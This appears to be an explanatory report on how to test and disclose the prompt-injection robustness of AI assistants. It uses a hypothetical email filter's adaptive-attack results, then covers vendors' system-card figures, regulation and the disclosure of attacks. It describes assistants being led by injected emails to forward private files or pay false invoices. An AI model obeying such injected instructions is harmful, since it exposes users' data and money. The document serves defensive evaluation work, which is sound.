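Suppose a company sells a filter called Tollgate, which checks emails before an assistant reads them. The company advertises "0% attack success" on its website. A full report might contain the following.

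| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Tollgate 1.3 at its default threshold; an assistant on a named closed model, 3 November version; no other safeguards |
| Threat model | An outsider sends the user one email, and wants the assistant to forward a private file or pay a false invoice. The claim covers text only |
| Knowledge and access | The attacker knows Tollgate's design, has its weights and sees the assistant's tool calls, but can't see inside the assistant's model |
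| Adaptation | A language model rewrites the email after seeing Tollgate's score and what the assistant did |
| Budget | Up to 100 attempts on each of 100 tasks, at about $3 per task |
| Judge | A program checks the simulated mailbox and bank. Two people read all the successes and 100 failures, and corrected three verdicts |
| Repeated runs | With Tollgate on, three full runs broke 44, 47 and 50 tasks. At least one run broke 61 |
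| False alarms | Tollgate flagged 60 of 1,000 harmless emails |
| Failed attacks | GCG found emails that passed the filter, but the assistant obeyed only two of them |
| Use in training | The developer trained Tollgate on the templates behind the fixed emails, but not on emails from the adaptive attack |

The results count tasks out of 100, with the adaptive figures averaged over the three runs.

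| Test | Without Tollgate | With Tollgate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed emails: tasks broken | 31 | 0 |
| Adaptive attack, 1 attempt | 38 | 4 |
| Adaptive attack, 10 attempts | 66 | 19 |
| Adaptive attack, 100 attempts | 88 | 47 |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 82 | 71 |

The website's claim is true, but it describes only the first row, and Tollgate had trained on the same kind of email. A customer who saw only that claim might let the assistant pay invoices unsupervised.

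The full report would lead to a different decision. If the assistant is open to the public, attackers can practise on their own accounts. In the test, 100 attempts were enough to break nearly half of the tasks, and the number of broken tasks was still rising, so the customer should require confirmation for payments. If only employees can use the assistant, an outsider may get just one try. The fall from 38 broken tasks to 4 could then make Tollgate worth buying, although an attacker with a copy of the filter could still practise on the copy.

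The customer would also learn that the assistant completes 11 fewer tasks with the filter on, and that someone who receives 50 harmless emails a day can expect about three false alarms.

### What AI companies publish

Anthropic's reports contain many of these items. According to VentureBeat, the company's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives attack success rates by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. When the agent used a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A reader who saw only the coding result would greatly underestimate the risk in the graphical interface.

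Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, specifies which configuration each test used. The tests used the final version unless the card says otherwise. It covers prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing separately, and has a section on outside red-teaming. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the agent tests left out the extra safeguards Anthropic uses in production, so they measure the model's own behaviour rather than the security of the finished product.

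OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) separates jailbreak tests that use fixed attacks, which it labels "static", from multi-turn ones, and it covers prompt injection in its own section. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a change log, which helps readers track revisions.

OpenAI reports separate scores for different kinds of injection too. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives the model's robustness as 99.99% against direct injections and 97.13% against indirect ones. By these figures, indirect injections succeeded 287 times as often, a difference that an average of the two scores would have hidden. But readers can't tell from the percentages alone how many attempts the attackers had or whether they adapted.

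Google DeepMind's 2026 paper on agent swarms states how many attempts its attackers had. Meta's figures, which VentureBeat reported in June 2026, are for separate guardrails rather than a model. On AgentDojo, two guardrails together cut the attack success rate from an undefended baseline of 17.6% to 1.75%, but VentureBeat objects that a public benchmark doesn't show how a real product would perform. VentureBeat also found that disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta differ on every point it compared, so a customer can't compare their scores directly.

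Important conditions can also disappear when other people repeat a company's figures:

- The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if these were independent, the true success rate could still be about 2.3%. The same article reports a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts in a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, so "solved" is too strong.
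- Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarises a result for Claude Fable 5 in coding as 0.41% success for adaptive attacks, with 200 attempts per scenario. If 0.41% is a share of scenarios, the attackers almost always failed. If it is a share of attempts, and those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, they would have broken more than half of the scenarios at least once.
- For Claude Opus 4.5, two accounts give success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The LaunchSafe study attributes them to adaptive attacks on coding agents, while The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a general Gray Swan benchmark. A reader who wants to compare these rates with another model's needs to know which test produced them.

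### Official guidance and legal duties

Government institutes mostly offer guidance and examples. Developers have no legal duty, for instance, to follow CAISI's advice to examine each attacker goal separately.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives a good example of how to state a test's limits. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured the models' hacking ability with their cyber safeguards disabled. AISI warns in the summary that the results don't show how the models perform with safeguards on, as they are in public use.

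Most of the items in the sample report are good practice rather than legal requirements. The EU's AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing, and they can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. Anthropic has a compliance framework that covers the California law and the EU code. These rules focus on severe risks from the most capable models, and don't prescribe a format for reporting how well a filter stops prompt injection.

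### Publishing defences and attacks

Other researchers can check a defence far more easily if its developer releases the code and the exact model tested. Carlini and colleagues report that a team examining the image defences of 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing their security. They also want developers to provide a simple way to run the whole defence. Nasr and colleagues similarly ask developers of language-model defences to let people type in attacks and see what happens.

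Releasing a defence also lets attackers practise on it. To limit this, a developer could instead offer a test page that caps the number of attempts, but outsiders would then have no access to gradients and could only run weaker tests.

Releasing attacks is riskier, because a working attack text may need only small changes to harm someone. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that criminals could misuse their methods, but argue that secrecy would be more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defences that only look secure. They published their methods and some example attacks, a few of them shortened. They also explained the purpose and scope of their human competition to the companies whose models they used in it.

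The original code was withheld, but the developers of SecPO later rebuilt the search attack and released a version of it. Withholding the code therefore only delayed access to the attack, for defenders as well as attackers.

The team that broke thirteen image defences in 2020 was more open. Before submitting its paper, the team contacted each defence's developers and offered them code or examples to check the results. All but one group replied and accepted that the attacks worked. The team then released all of its code. Full release was easier to justify because the attacks fooled research classifiers rather than agents with access to people's email or money.

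Testers can also report a weakness privately and publish after the developer has had time to respond. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and sent OpenAI its first findings four days later. OpenAI provided updated versions on 6 November and released the model on 17 November. SecureBio published its summary on 2 December, after OpenAI had fixed the weakness.

A delay helps less if the developer can't fix the problem. A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded, and retraining a model against one injection may leave it vulnerable to a reworded version. The developer can still use the time to restrict what the agent may do.

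Giving outside testers special access allows some independent checking without publishing any attacks. SecureBio's access included a variant of the model with no biological safeguards, so it could assess the model's abilities separately from its safeguards. Anthropic also lets outside evaluators test different versions of its models, though it runs most of its evaluations itself. The public has to trust the outside testers, and the developer usually chooses them and decides how long they have. SecureBio had 18 days between first access and its final report, which is little time to develop an attack against an unfamiliar defence.

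Testers can publish the full report, the results for each task, and search code with harmless goals, such as making an agent send a test message. They can share the most dangerous attack texts only with the developer and vetted testers. Keeping some texts private also keeps them useful for later tests, since developers may train new models on anything that becomes public.
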